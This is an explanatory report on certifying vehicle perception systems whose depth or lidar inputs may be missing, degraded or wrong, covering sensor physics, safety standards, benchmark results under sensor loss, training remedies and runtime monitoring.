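# Safety certification of perception systems that rely on optional sensor inputs

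## What is an optional sensor input, and what does it mean to certify a perception system?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings. In a driverless car, it locates lanes, vehicles and people so that other software can plan the steering and braking. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, split perception into two steps. A sensory channel produces data, such as images or radar returns, and algorithms then interpret the data. In their example, a pedestrian is standing still, but the algorithm can only produce uncertain hypotheses about whether the pedestrian is moving. That uncertainty depends on the sensors as well as the software.

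Many perception systems use more than one modality, or kind of sensor data, such as camera images, lidar points, radar returns or depth maps. Sensor fusion combines several modalities into one estimate of the surroundings. Often a system relies mainly on one modality and uses another as an auxiliary input, which makes the system more accurate but is not required for it to run.

Depth is the usual example of an optional input. A depth map records the distance at each pixel, which a colour image does not, and an RGB-D camera supplies both. According to *GeomPrompt* (Jaganathan and Vela, 2026), depth helps a network label the pixels of a scene by sharpening object boundaries, separating things that look alike, and improving its grasp of the layout. For example, a person in a grey coat against a grey wall is easier to pick out by distance than by colour.

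Software that "can run without" depth still produces an output when depth is missing, but that output may not be good enough to drive on. Engineers must also fill the network's depth input with something. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists the common fillers: a masking token, a stream of zeros, or a "null" vector learned in training. Jaganathan and Vela set every depth pixel to zero for their camera-only baseline. A network trained only on real depth has not processed such a filler before. For this reason, some developers use modality dropout, which hides one modality at random during training so that the network learns to work without it.

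A hypothetical small driverless vehicle delivers parcels around a town. It detects people with cameras and a neural network, and brakes for them. It usually has a depth sensor that feeds the same network, but the maker also sells a cheaper version with only cameras, and the sensor on the full version sometimes stops working. An input mode is one combination of available inputs with which the system may operate, so this vehicle has two input modes, cameras with depth and cameras alone.

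### Where depth comes from

*A Survey on RGB-D Datasets* (2022) sorts depth sensors into stereo cameras, structured light, time-of-flight cameras and lidar. These sensors measure depth using either triangulation or the travel time of light.

A stereo system has two cameras a known distance apart. Software finds the same physical point in both images and works out where the two lines of sight cross. In a simple camera with focal length *f*, a point at sideways offset *X* and distance *Z* appears at position *fX/Z* in the image. A second camera, shifted sideways by *B*, records the same point at *f(X − B)/Z*. The difference between the two positions, the disparity *d*, is *fB/Z*, so *Z = fB/d*. Suppose the delivery vehicle's cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sit 20 centimetres apart. A person 10 metres away then shifts by 20 pixels between the images, and a person 40 metres away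 by 5. A matching error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about half a metre for the nearer person and by seven to ten metres for the farther one. Zollhöfer (2019), in *Commodity RGB-D Sensors*, notes more generally that triangulation becomes less accurate with distance and more accurate with a wider gap between the cameras.

Structured light uses the same geometry but replaces one camera with a projector, which casts a known pattern, normally in infrared, onto the scene. The pattern gives the software something to match even on a blank wall. Projecting it takes energy, which limits the range; Zollhöfer puts the normal maximum at 15 metres.

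Time-of-flight sensors emit light and measure how long it takes to return. Depth is the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach a person 10 metres away and return, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. Some of these cameras measure the phase shift of a modulated light wave instead of timing a pulse. Phase repeats, so at a modulation of 30 megahertz an object 6 metres away gives the same reading as one at 1 metre, unless the camera combines several frequencies. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (2020) calls this the phase-wrapping ambiguity. Lidar is also a time-of-flight sensor. It sends out laser pulses, in many designs using rotating mirrors, works outdoors and can reach much farther than structured light. According to *Gated Stereo* (2023),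 sunlight has limited phase-measuring cameras to indoor use. A vehicle on a street would more plausibly carry a lidar or a stereo pair.

A neural network can also estimate a depth map from a single camera image, without a depth sensor. The estimate has the same format as a sensor's depth map, with a distance at every pixel, and the detection network can take it as the same input, but it contains no new measurement. Since image position depends only on the ratio *X/Z*, an adult of 1.8 metres at a distance of 10 metres and a small child of 0.9 metres at 5 metres take up the same height in the picture. *Gated Stereo* describes this scale ambiguity as fundamental and says that only a further measurement, such as the vehicle's speed or a lidar reading, can resolve it. Large single-image models rely instead on what *The 3D Mirage* (2025) calls statistical priors, meaning what scenes in the training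 data usually looked like.

If *G* computes depth from the image *x*, and *S* is the detector that takes image and depth, then *S(x, G(x))* is a function of *x* alone. This combination may still perform better than the detector did before, because *G* can add knowledge from its own training. GeomPrompt uses this approach to generate a depth-like channel from the image for a network that has lost the real one. But if glare hides a person from the camera, that person will also be missing from the estimated depth. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several channels meant to back each other up.

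Flat pictures that look three-dimensional show the difference between estimating depth and measuring it, although two papers describe stereo's performance on them differently. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested depth methods on surfaces that simulate three dimensions, such as realistic artwork, and reports that the illusions fooled both single-image and stereo methods. *The 3D Mirage* examines the same results in more detail and reports that standard stereo did very well on richly textured illusions, because the two views agree with each other on a flat surface. Both accounts can be right if stereo failed mainly on shiny and transparent surfaces, where matching between the views breaks down.

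### Absent, degraded and wrong

An input can fail in three ways, and they pose very different problems.

An absent input delivers no data, as when the lidar's processing unit fails. A degraded input delivers data with less information in it. *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* reviews studies of how dust on a lidar's window changes the maximum distance at which the sensor can detect objects. With a dusty window, the delivery vehicle would still get clean points from the nearby kerb but none from the person at the far end of the street. A wrong input looks normal but is false. If a pulse hits a mirrored shopfront and bounces to another object before it returns, the sensor outputs the length of the detour, and open space appears where the glass is.

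A dead sensor stream is easy to detect if the system has a check for it, but a false depth map with normal density and range is much harder to detect. An input failure that no part of the system detects is called a silent loss. A runtime monitor is meant to prevent silent losses by checking during operation whether the inputs or outputs can be trusted.

Each source of depth has its own typical gaps and its own typical falsehoods. The first three rows below follow Zollhöfer.

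| Source of depth | What leaves gaps | What produces false distances |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo cameras | Plain surfaces, darkness | Repeated patterns that match in the wrong place |
| Structured light | Strong sunlight, dark surfaces, edges that block the pattern | Shiny or transparent surfaces |
| Time of flight, including lidar | Dark surfaces that return no light | Mirrors and glass; object edges, where one pixel mixes near and far |
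| Estimate from one image | Nothing: the network fills every pixel | Flat pictures, misjudged scale |

An estimate from one image (the last row) has no gaps, so its errors are always wrong data, and no hole in the map reveals them.

Real failures do not always fit one category. Glass can produce false distances, but it can also produce no reading at all. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) shows glass walls, windows and mirrors leaving large holes in the output of both a structured-light and a stereo camera. For the whole image, such a depth map is degraded, but for a person standing inside the hole, depth is absent. Researchers also draw the lines differently. Jaganathan and Vela distinguish only missing from degraded depth. The corruptions they use to simulate degraded depth include holes, noise, blur and a "scale shift", which, judging by its name, leaves the map complete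 but the distances off, and so would count as wrong here. Their introduction also states, citing a source but not testing the claim, that depth is often least trustworthy in the settings where it would help most. If so, a system's average accuracy with depth overstates what depth contributes in the hard cases.

An optional input can be missing by design or lost during use. The cheaper delivery vehicle is designed without depth, so its maker can train a network for cameras alone, lower the top speed and test exactly that configuration. The full version can lose depth during use, perhaps while moving at a speed suitable only with depth. A monitor takes time to detect the loss, and the system then has to change its behavior.

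Laboratory tests mostly resemble the cheaper version. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, the model trains on all modalities, and when an image-and-text system is tested, for instance, the same modality is missing from every example. Such a test measures steady-state performance after a loss, but not performance during the transition. It also differs from a properly designed cheaper version, whose network would not need to have trained on depth.

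### The safety case and two kinds of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers build one. Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and ask how each component could contribute to them. They then derive safety requirements for the component (here, the person detector) and collect evidence that it meets them. Someone must approve the case before deployment, and the developers must maintain it for as long as the system operates. For a perception component, Czarnecki and Salay want the requirements to state a detection range, bounds on uncertainty, and timing, all of which vary with the situation. Losing depth does not by itself relax any of these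 requirements. If the vehicle needs to detect a person at 20 metres in order to stop, it needs to do so with or without depth, unless it also slows down.

In automated driving, the stated environment is called the operational design domain (ODD). It covers the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the designers specified the system. Hodge and colleagues note that no guarantee of safety can be assumed to hold outside it. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), also counts the condition of the driving system, including its sensing capabilities, as part of the ODD. The maker of the delivery vehicle could therefore write "depth sensor working" into the ODD. Losing the sensor would then take the vehicle outside its domain, and it would have to move to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped or otherwise safer state that a system reaches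 when it cannot continue its task. Alternatively, the maker could include both input modes in the ODD, but would then have to provide evidence for both.

Road-vehicle standards also divide safety by the cause of the hazard. Functional safety, the subject of the ISO 26262 series, concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, concerns hazards that arise without such a malfunction because the system's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. ISO calls a circumstance that exposes this weakness a triggering condition.

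Loss of depth can fall under functional safety or SOTIF. Suppose the delivery vehicle's lidar stops returning points. If the receiver has burnt out, the loss is a matter of functional safety. If the receiver works but road spray has left a film of mud on its window, the loss belongs to SOTIF. The detection network gets much the same input in both cases. Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020), in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, make the same distinction. They assign defective internal parts to ISO 26262, and dirt, bad weather, shifted mountings and damaged covers to SOTIF. They worked with earlier editions, and one of their assignments is now out of date, because they put security attacks under SOTIF and the 2022 standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

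A single incident can also involve both kinds of safety. If the receiver burns out, the vehicle may correctly switch to cameras alone, which then miss a pedestrian at dusk. A hardware fault started the sequence, but the miss comes from a performance limitation of the camera-only mode. ISO lists poor robustness to "sensor input variations" among the causes that SOTIF has to address, and it notes that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality to be safe. So "if depth fails, fall back to the cameras" seems to work as a functional-safety measure only if a SOTIF argument has already shown that the cameras suffice.

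### What "certify" means

"Certification" can mean at least four things. The first is approval by a public authority before sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the requirements, and the manufacturer then declares that each vehicle it builds conforms to the approved type. A type can include variants and versions, so one approval can cover vehicles that are not identical. Whether one approval could cover the delivery vehicle both with and without its depth sensor would depend on the detailed criteria.

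In the United States, manufacturers must certify that their vehicles comply with all applicable federal standards and exercise "reasonable care" in doing so, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency itself does not issue type approvals or certify vehicles.

Assessment by an independent body may or may not be part of an approval system. In the European scheme, the authority designates a "technical service", a laboratory or assessment organisation that carries out the tests and inspections. A company can also choose to hire an outside assessor to examine its safety case. The assessor's expert judgement is useful, but it does not by itself give the company permission to sell.

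Machine-learning researchers use "certified" in a mathematical sense, unrelated to approval by an authority. A certified robustness bound is a proof that a network's output stays the same for every input within some distance *ε* of a given input *x*. Such formal results can serve as evidence in a safety case; Hodge and colleagues include formal tests, where possible, among the checks on a model before deployment. The proof shows that the output is stable, not that it is correct, and it holds only around the inputs for which someone has computed it.

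Such a proof also helps little when a sensor is lost. A bound for small errors in the depth map does not cover replacing the whole map with zeros, which is a very large change. To cover every possible depth failure, the proof would have to show that, for a given camera image, the detector gives the same answer whatever the depth map contains. That might be provable for a person in plain view, but not for a person whom the network finds only because of the depth data, since the claim is then false.

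## How much accuracy is lost when the extra input is missing or wrong?

The loss depends heavily on the network's training data, and it can be almost total. BEVFusion detects objects around a car from camera images and lidar points. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, measured its accuracy at 66.9 on a 100-point scale with both sensors, 56.4 without the cameras and 1.1 without the lidar. Cameras alone can do much better. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, report 35.6 for BEVFusion running on cameras only. So the full delivery vehicle with a failed depth sensor could detect people much worse than the cheaper vehicle that never had one.

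Most of the recent evidence comes from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The recording cars carried six cameras, a 32-beam lidar and five radars. The lidar corresponds to the depth sensor on the delivery vehicle.

### How the scores work

A detector outputs boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence. In the nuScenes benchmark, a box is correct if its centre is within a set distance, measured along the ground, of the centre of a real object of that class. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. The benchmark computes it for each of ten classes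 at matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the mean of these values is the mean average precision (mAP).

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five errors, which concern a box's position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (for example, whether a car is parked or moving):

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors] / 10

*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) lists BEVFusion's results on the benchmark's test scenes as an mAP of 0.702 and errors of 0.261, 0.239, 0.329, 0.260 and 0.134. The NDS adds five times the mAP to the sum of one minus each error, then divides the total by 10, counting any error above 1 as 1. The mAP contributes 3.51 and the errors contribute 3.777, so the NDS is 0.729.

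The benchmark computes the error terms in NDS only on objects that the detector found, so a detector that misses nearly everything can still get an NDS above zero. BEVFusion without lidar has an NDS of 10.7, of which about half a point comes from its mAP. mAP is less misleading when sensors are missing, so the numbers below are mAP in percent unless marked NDS.

### Why a fused network comes to depend on one sensor

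*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) notes that driving datasets generally contain complete data from every sensor. A network that always receives both inputs during training is not trained to work with only one.

Suppose, for example, that the delivery vehicle estimates a person's distance as a weighted average of a lidar reading, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and a camera estimate, with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the squared error, which gives about 0.99 for the lidar and 0.01 for the camera. If the person is 20 metres away and the system replaces a lost input with zero, losing the camera changes the estimate to 19.8 metres, while losing the lidar changes it to 0.2 metres. The weights are already the best ones for the training data, so more training on the same data would not help.

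Neural networks probably have a second problem, which comes from the order in which they learn. Training adjusts each part of a network according to the error that remains, so if the lidar part soon locates most objects, the camera part learns little about locating them.

BEVFusion's structure allows both effects. For each image position, its camera part predicts the probability of each of a set of distances and spreads the image features along the line of sight accordingly. It then flattens the result onto a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of the ground. The lidar part fills a second grid, and further layers combine the two grids and detect objects. In ordinary training, those layers never receive an empty lidar grid.

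Kumar and colleagues also report 64.7 for lidar alone. Their single-sensor figures seem to come from versions of BEVFusion trained for one sensor, since the fused network scores much lower when it loses an input. If so, the fused network scores 8 points below a lidar-only network when it loses the cameras, and 34 points below a camera-only network when it loses the lidar. The comparison is rough, because Essl and colleagues retrained BEVFusion with a small change, and their version scores 1.6 points lower before losing any input.

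The collapse also occurs in CMT, a quite different design that uses a transformer to look up image and lidar features without first building a shared grid. In tests by Li and colleagues, it scored 70.1 with both sensors, 60.0 with lidar alone and 0.26 with cameras alone.

Some detectors cannot run without one of their sensors. In *CrossRay3D*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed sensors from four detectors. One of them, TransFusion, first proposes objects from the lidar data and then refines the proposals using the images, so without lidar it has nothing to refine. SparseFusion uses a separate detection stage for each sensor and cannot function when either is completely absent. Yang and colleagues' own detector, CrossRay3D, scored 34.0 without lidar and 66.5 without cameras, compared with 70.0 for its base version with both sensors working. They attribute its resilience to not relying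 heavily on any single modality, but that explanation fits the results badly, since the detector loses half its accuracy without lidar and about a twentieth without cameras.

Yang and colleagues also report 32.0 without lidar for a different detector called "BEVFusion", published by another group in 2022. The difference between this result and the 1.1 above shows how much accuracy without lidar depends on design details that a product description would hardly mention.

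A detector that stops may be safer than one that scores 1.1. A stop is obvious, but the failing detector still outputs boxes in the right format, so a runtime monitor has to detect that they are nearly worthless.

### Losing part of the data

Kumar and colleagues simulated bad weather by randomly deleting lidar points from each frame, at five levels from 30 to 90 percent. They did not retrain BEVFusion, so their results are for a network that was not trained on frames with these deletions.

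| Lidar points deleted | Lidar alone | Lidar with clean camera images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

Accuracy declines slowly at first, and the cameras help more as the lidar gets worse. They add about 4 points to the score when the lidar is clean and 16 when nine-tenths of its data is gone. With no lidar data at all, however, Essl and colleagues' version of the network scored 1.1, far below the roughly 35 that the table might lead a reader to expect from the cameras alone. The camera features seem to help mainly where some lidar data remains to anchor them. Tests with a progressively degraded sensor therefore cannot replace a test with the sensor off, even if accuracy declines smoothly across them.

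The loss of accuracy also depends on where the lidar points are missing. When the lidar lost half of its field of view in Yang and colleagues' tests, the 2022 detector scored 45.5 and CrossRay3D scored 54.9. Randomly deleting 60 percent of the points lowered the other BEVFusion's score by less than 5. These are different networks, but it makes sense that losing half the field would do more harm, because a nearby car may then have no points on it, whereas random deletion still leaves some. A patch of mud on the delivery vehicle's lidar window is more like losing part of the field than like random deletion.

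Damage to the camera images reduced the fused network's accuracy much less. Kumar and colleagues took dirt patterns from WoodScape, a set of images from soiled car cameras, and blurred the corresponding parts of the nuScenes images. Camera-only accuracy fell from 35.6 to 20.9, but the fused network lost under 3 points, to score 65.7. The blur left some information in the covered areas, so thick mud would probably reduce accuracy more.

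### When the data is wrong

Essl and colleagues also ran BEVFusion on MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that applies artificial faults to nuScenes at three severities. They used five kinds of fault, including spatial misalignment, where the camera and lidar data don't line up in space, and temporal misalignment, where they come from different moments. With either misalignment, the combined data can be wrong even when each sensor's data is good. The table gives BEVFusion's NDS. For comparison, it scored 70.3 with clean data, 53.6 with no cameras and 10.7 with no lidar.

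| Fault | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial misalignment | 58.4 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| Temporal misalignment | 62.8 | 53.9 | 46.8 |
| Fewer lidar beams | 63.4 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 64.8 | 59.8 | 34.5 |
| Motion blur | 66.9 | 58.7 | 49.9 |

Of the faults considered here, losing the lidar altogether hurts BEVFusion most. A medium or severe spatial misalignment between the lidar and the cameras reduces accuracy more than losing the cameras does, so BEVFusion would do better in that case if the vehicle switched its cameras off. If the vehicle switched the lidar off instead, accuracy would collapse. A fallback rule such as "when the sensors disagree, trust the cameras" could therefore turn a moderate loss of accuracy into a near-total one.

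Essl and colleagues' retrained detector, also named SB-BEVFusion, has learned to run on lidar alone. It reaches an NDS of 69.6 without the camera, almost the same as its 69.7 with both sensors. Mild spatial misalignment lowers the score to 59.2, so a slightly misplaced camera harms this network far more than a missing one.

False lidar data can do similar harm. Narayanan and colleagues include results on nuScenes-C, another set of artificial corruptions. Its "compensation" corruption disturbs the correction for the car's own movement, which puts lidar points in the wrong places. This lowered BEVFusion's score from 68.5 to 27.6 and TransFusion's from 66.4 to 9.0, whereas simulated snow lowered BEVFusion's by about 6 points. A score of 27.6 is much better than the 1.1 without lidar but below the 35.6 for the camera-only version, so a network that could work properly on its cameras would have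 done better by ignoring the lidar.

Losing a sensor is the worst case for a network that depends on it and was trained only on complete data, but for a network that can work without the sensor, false data is often worse than missing data. Remedies for missing inputs therefore solve only part of the problem, and they make it more important to detect false inputs.

Vibration and heat shift sensors slightly on their mounts, and Narayanan and colleagues cite drifts of 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles in use. Their detector, MambaFusion, has a module that estimates the offset between the two grids and shifts the features to match. When the camera was misaligned by 1 degree and 10 centimetres, NDS fell from 73.2 to 67.9 in an early version without the module, and from 74.8 to 71.6 with it. The module reduces the loss from this one kind of false data and slightly raises accuracy even with clean data.

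### Training with inputs missing

Modality dropout is the simplest remedy. Developers hide the lidar data in some training examples but keep the same penalty for missed objects, so the camera part of the network has to learn to locate objects too. In the weighted-average example, the system would learn one set of weights for when it has both readings and another for when it has only the camera estimate, provided it can tell that the lidar reading is missing.

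SB-BEVFusion gives the camera and lidar grids the same shape. The network averages them when both are present, and when one is missing, it passes on the other unchanged. All later layers are shared. Each training example appears three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar only and once with cameras only. Essl and colleagues froze the sensor-specific parts of the network and trained the rest for three rounds on this enlarged set. Without lidar, accuracy rose from 1.1 to 20.0. Without cameras, it rose from 56.4 to 64.5, about the same as the lidar-only network's. With both sensors, accuracy barely changed, as mAP rose by half a point and NDS fell by 0.6.

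But 20.0 is far below 35.6. The frozen camera part may explain some of the gap, because it learned its features in a network that also had lidar. Essl and colleagues also tested UniBEV, which uses the same kind of grid-building method for both sensors. It scored 35.0 without lidar, about the same as a camera-only BEVFusion. With both sensors it scored 64.2, 2.7 points below BEVFusion. UniBEV also differs from BEVFusion in other ways, so the 2.7 points can't all be attributed to making it robust to missing lidar.

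MambaFusion looks better still. Its developers hid a modality with a probability of 0.15 during training. They report that the detector's mAP of 74.9 falls to about 50.4 without lidar (67.3 percent of the original) and about 63.8 without cameras (85.2 percent). It keeps more of its NDS, 79.7 percent without lidar and 87.9 percent without cameras, partly for the reason given above.

Narayanan and colleagues report no results for the detector without dropout, so their paper doesn't show how much of the retained accuracy comes from dropout, or how much dropout reduces accuracy when both sensors work. The 50.4 is also surprisingly high, since BEVFormer, the camera-only detector whose camera design MambaFusion adapts, scores 41.7 in the same paper. The paper also gives two different average position errors for the same model on the same scenes, 0.618 and 0.222 metres. The 0.618 is wrong, because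 under the NDS formula, that error and the others listed beside it would limit the NDS to 71.3, and the paper reports 77.9. The 0.222 is consistent with the reported score. These problems don't disprove the retention figures, but a safety case should not rest on them without a second measurement.

The table collects the mAP results for complete loss of a sensor. The MambaFusion values are calculated from the percentages.

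| Detector | Source | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| CMT | Li and colleagues | 70.1 | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| CrossRay3D | Yang and colleagues | 70.0 | 34.0 | 66.5 |
| SB-BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| UniBEV | Essl and colleagues | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| MambaFusion | Narayanan and colleagues | 74.9 | 50.4 | 63.8 |

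Li and colleagues write that CMT's training randomly masks the camera inputs. If the published weights they tested were trained this way, it is unsurprising that the detector copes without cameras but fails completely without lidar, which was never hidden during training. In a safety case, "trained with modality dropout" means little unless the developers also state which input they hid, how often, and what they put in its place.

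Training with missing sensors also does very little to improve accuracy on corrupted data. A vehicle on the road needs absolute accuracy, and the NDS averaged over all fifteen corruption settings is 52.7 for BEVFusion, 53.2 for SB-BEVFusion and 52.5 for UniBEV. Essl and colleagues claim large gains in robustness, but their summary measure divides each detector's corrupted scores by its clean score. UniBEV comes out well ahead of BEVFusion on this measure because its clean score is the lowest of the three.

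### Separate branches with a router

Modality dropout still sends all inputs through one shared network. In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) instead give their detector three branches, for camera features, lidar features and both together. They argue that a single fused representation lets a damaged sensor spoil good evidence from the other.

A detector of this kind starts with a set of candidate objects. For each candidate, a small network (the router) combines the sensor features near it with a summary of the whole scene, which reflects conditions such as weather and time of day. The router then picks the branch most likely to be reliable, and that branch produces the final box. In one frame, a distant pedestrian with very few lidar points can go to the camera branch while a nearby car goes to the lidar branch.

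The developers train the branches first, then the scene summary and finally the router. To train the router, they deliberately damage or hide one sensor's data and treat the branch that does not use that sensor as the correct choice. Training in stages gave 71.1, compared with 65.7 for training everything at once.

On clean data, the full detector scored 71.1 and a version with only the fusion branch scored 70.7, so adding the other branches did not reduce accuracy. In simulated fog, SARFusion scored 69.2, compared with 54.1 for BEVFusion and 61.4 for CMT. In snow, which degrades both sensors, its lead over BEVFusion shrank to 2 points. Zhao and colleagues show that the router sends most candidates to the camera branch when the lidar fails, but they do not report the detector's accuracy in that case.

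The approach also adds a router, which can itself fail. With three branches and no router, accuracy fell to 52.4, far below that of the single fusion branch. A router that chooses poorly in conditions outside its training could cause a loss of that size even when both sensors work. Developers would need to test the router's choices as well as the branches.

MambaFusion uses a softer version of the same idea. For each grid cell, it predicts how uncertain the camera and lidar features are and weights each by one over its predicted variance, much like the distance example, except that the weights vary by cell. This works only if the predictions are right, because a false lidar reading with a low predicted variance would keep almost all of its weight.

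### Rebuilding the missing features

ModalPatch fills the gap with a prediction from the recent past. It works as an add-on to an existing detector, whose weights stay frozen:

1. The module stores each sensor's features from the last six frames.
2. When an input is missing, it predicts how the features have changed since the last frame and adds that change to the stored ones.
3. It estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each location.
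4. It then refines the prediction using the other sensor's features, giving uncertain locations less weight.

Li and colleagues tested the module by dropping the camera and lidar inputs independently at random, each with a probability of 10, 30 or 50 percent. At 50 percent, a quarter of all frames have no data from either sensor. Without the module, the detector received zeros in place of the missing data or, in UniBEV's case, used its built-in handling of missing inputs.

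| Detector | No drops | 10% dropped, without and with the module | 50% dropped, without and with the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 / 63.4 | 27.7 / 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 / 68.0 | 27.2 / 44.2 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 / 62.7 | 35.5 / 46.3 |

When all inputs arrive, the detector uses the real features and its accuracy stays the same. The method slows detection, with the average speed over four detectors falling from 5.33 to 4.90 frames per second at a 50 percent drop rate. Both speeds are low for a moving vehicle, although they depend on the graphics card that Li and colleagues used.

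The method suits short interruptions. With independent drops at 50 percent, an outage lasts two frames on average. If a lidar fails permanently, the module has to store its own predictions and predict again from those, so errors build up. The stored features also can't include a child who steps out from behind a parked van after the sensors have failed. The detector may still detect the child if the cameras work and it can use them alone. CMT can barely do this, and Li and colleagues say the module helps little with such detectors. It raised CMT's score from 0.02 to 0.17 when only the cameras were available and half of their frames were missing.

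### Estimating depth from the image

A network can also replace the lost depth with an estimate from the camera image, as GeomPrompt does for networks that label RGB-D images. The driving results give a rough idea of how well this can work, because BEVFusion's camera part already estimates a distance for everything in the image. BEVFusion scores 35.6 with those estimates alone and 64.7 with distances measured by lidar. Yang and colleagues list StreamPETR, a better camera-only detector that also uses earlier frames, at 43.3, which is still more than 20 points below lidar.

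The accuracy a network loses when its depth map is missing is not the same as the accuracy it gains when an estimated map is supplied instead. That gain depends on how much the network relies on its depth channel and how closely the estimate resembles the real sensor's data. The estimator does not reduce accuracy while the real sensor works, since the system need not use it, but it does need computing power and has to be ready when the sensor fails.

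All of these experiments concern lidar on cars. A delivery robot with an RGB-D camera has a different range, different kinds of gaps in its data and often a different task, such as labelling pixels or gripping objects. Developers of such robots should still expect dependence on one sensor, because the mechanism behind it is general, but the size of the loss in the table above does not apply to them.

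### What these scores leave out

A safety case for the delivery vehicle needs an estimate of how often the vehicle would fail to detect a person close enough to be hit. An average detection score does not measure this, for several reasons.

mAP averages the scores of ten object classes equally, so pedestrians count no more than traffic cones. In MambaFusion's results, pedestrians score 93.4 and construction vehicles 32.8. If losing lidar lowered the pedestrian score by 30 points and left the other classes unchanged, mAP would fall by only 3 points.

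Accuracy also varies with distance. Narayanan and colleagues report scores of 80.0 for objects within 20 metres, 68.5 between 20 and 30 metres and 56.0 beyond that, all with both sensors working. Their percentages for a missing lidar are averages over all distances, so the 67.3 percent retained doesn't show where the loss falls. It could fall mostly on distant cars, which matter less to a slow vehicle, or it could include people a few metres ahead.

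The matching rule is also lenient for this purpose. At the loosest setting, a box counts as correct if it is within 4 metres of the real object, a distance that may separate a person on the pavement from one in the road. mAP covers all confidence thresholds, whereas a vehicle in use brakes at a particular one.

The score treats each frame separately, but a vehicle that misses a person in one frame can still avoid a collision if it detects them in the next. Kumar and colleagues show an example in which a system with 90 percent of its lidar points deleted missed an object and detected it five samples later, when it was closer. The labelled samples in nuScenes are half a second apart, so the delay was about 2.5 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second covers 12.5 metres. Estimating collision risk from detection scores requires information about such delays and distances,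 and much more test data.

Finally, the damage in these tests is artificial. Kumar and colleagues simulated it because nuScenes contains too few cases of severe fog, rain or dirt for a controlled study. Their random deletion is repeatable, but it removes points evenly across the scene, while real fog and dust shorten the sensor's range. The name of a simulated fault is also a poor guide to its strength. BEVFusion gets an mAP of 54.1 in the fog of nuScenes-C but an NDS of only 34.5 in the severe fog of MultiCorrupt, although its NDS on clean data is higher than its mAP. Such simulations can show that a network depends on one sensor, and can be used to compare two remedies under the same conditions. The delivery vehicle's maker would have to use real dirt on the real vehicle to measure how well it detects people through a dirty lidar window on a wet evening.

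## How does a system notice that an input has failed, and what should it do then?

A fallback mode does not protect anyone until the vehicle switches to it. While a failed depth input goes unnoticed, the delivery vehicle keeps driving at a speed suited to a working depth sensor. A safety case therefore also needs evidence about the runtime monitor, showing which failures it detects, how quickly it detects them, and how often it raises a false alarm.

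The table lists the main detection methods, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Method | Absent input | Degraded input | Wrong input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for missing or late data | Caught | Missed, unless whole frames drop out | Only late or frozen data |
| Sensor self-tests | Mostly caught | Caught above a set threshold | Only faults inside the sensor |
| Comparison between sensors | Caught | Caught if the results differ enough | Caught if the other sensor is right |
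| Out-of-distribution detection | Depends on the training data | Often caught | Mostly missed |
| The network's own uncertainty | Unreliable | Often caught | Mostly missed |

### Missing and late data

The easiest check is a timer that marks a sensor as impaired if no data arrives from it for a set time. Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues use this check in *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, on a test platform with three time-of-flight cameras, a radar and an ordinary camera. A lidar running at 10 frames per second delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds, so its timeout has to be longer than that. If it is only slightly longer, every dropped frame raises an alarm.

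Data can arrive on time and still be old. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) recommend checking timestamps and frame order to catch such faults. Their fault simulator delays camera and lidar frames by up to 0.8 seconds, in which time a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 16 metres. It also simulates a frozen lidar by repeating the last good frame. If the frozen sensor still put a fresh timestamp on each copy, the copies would pass a timestamp check. Comparing the contents of successive frames should catch the repetition, because noise makes real measurements almost never identical.

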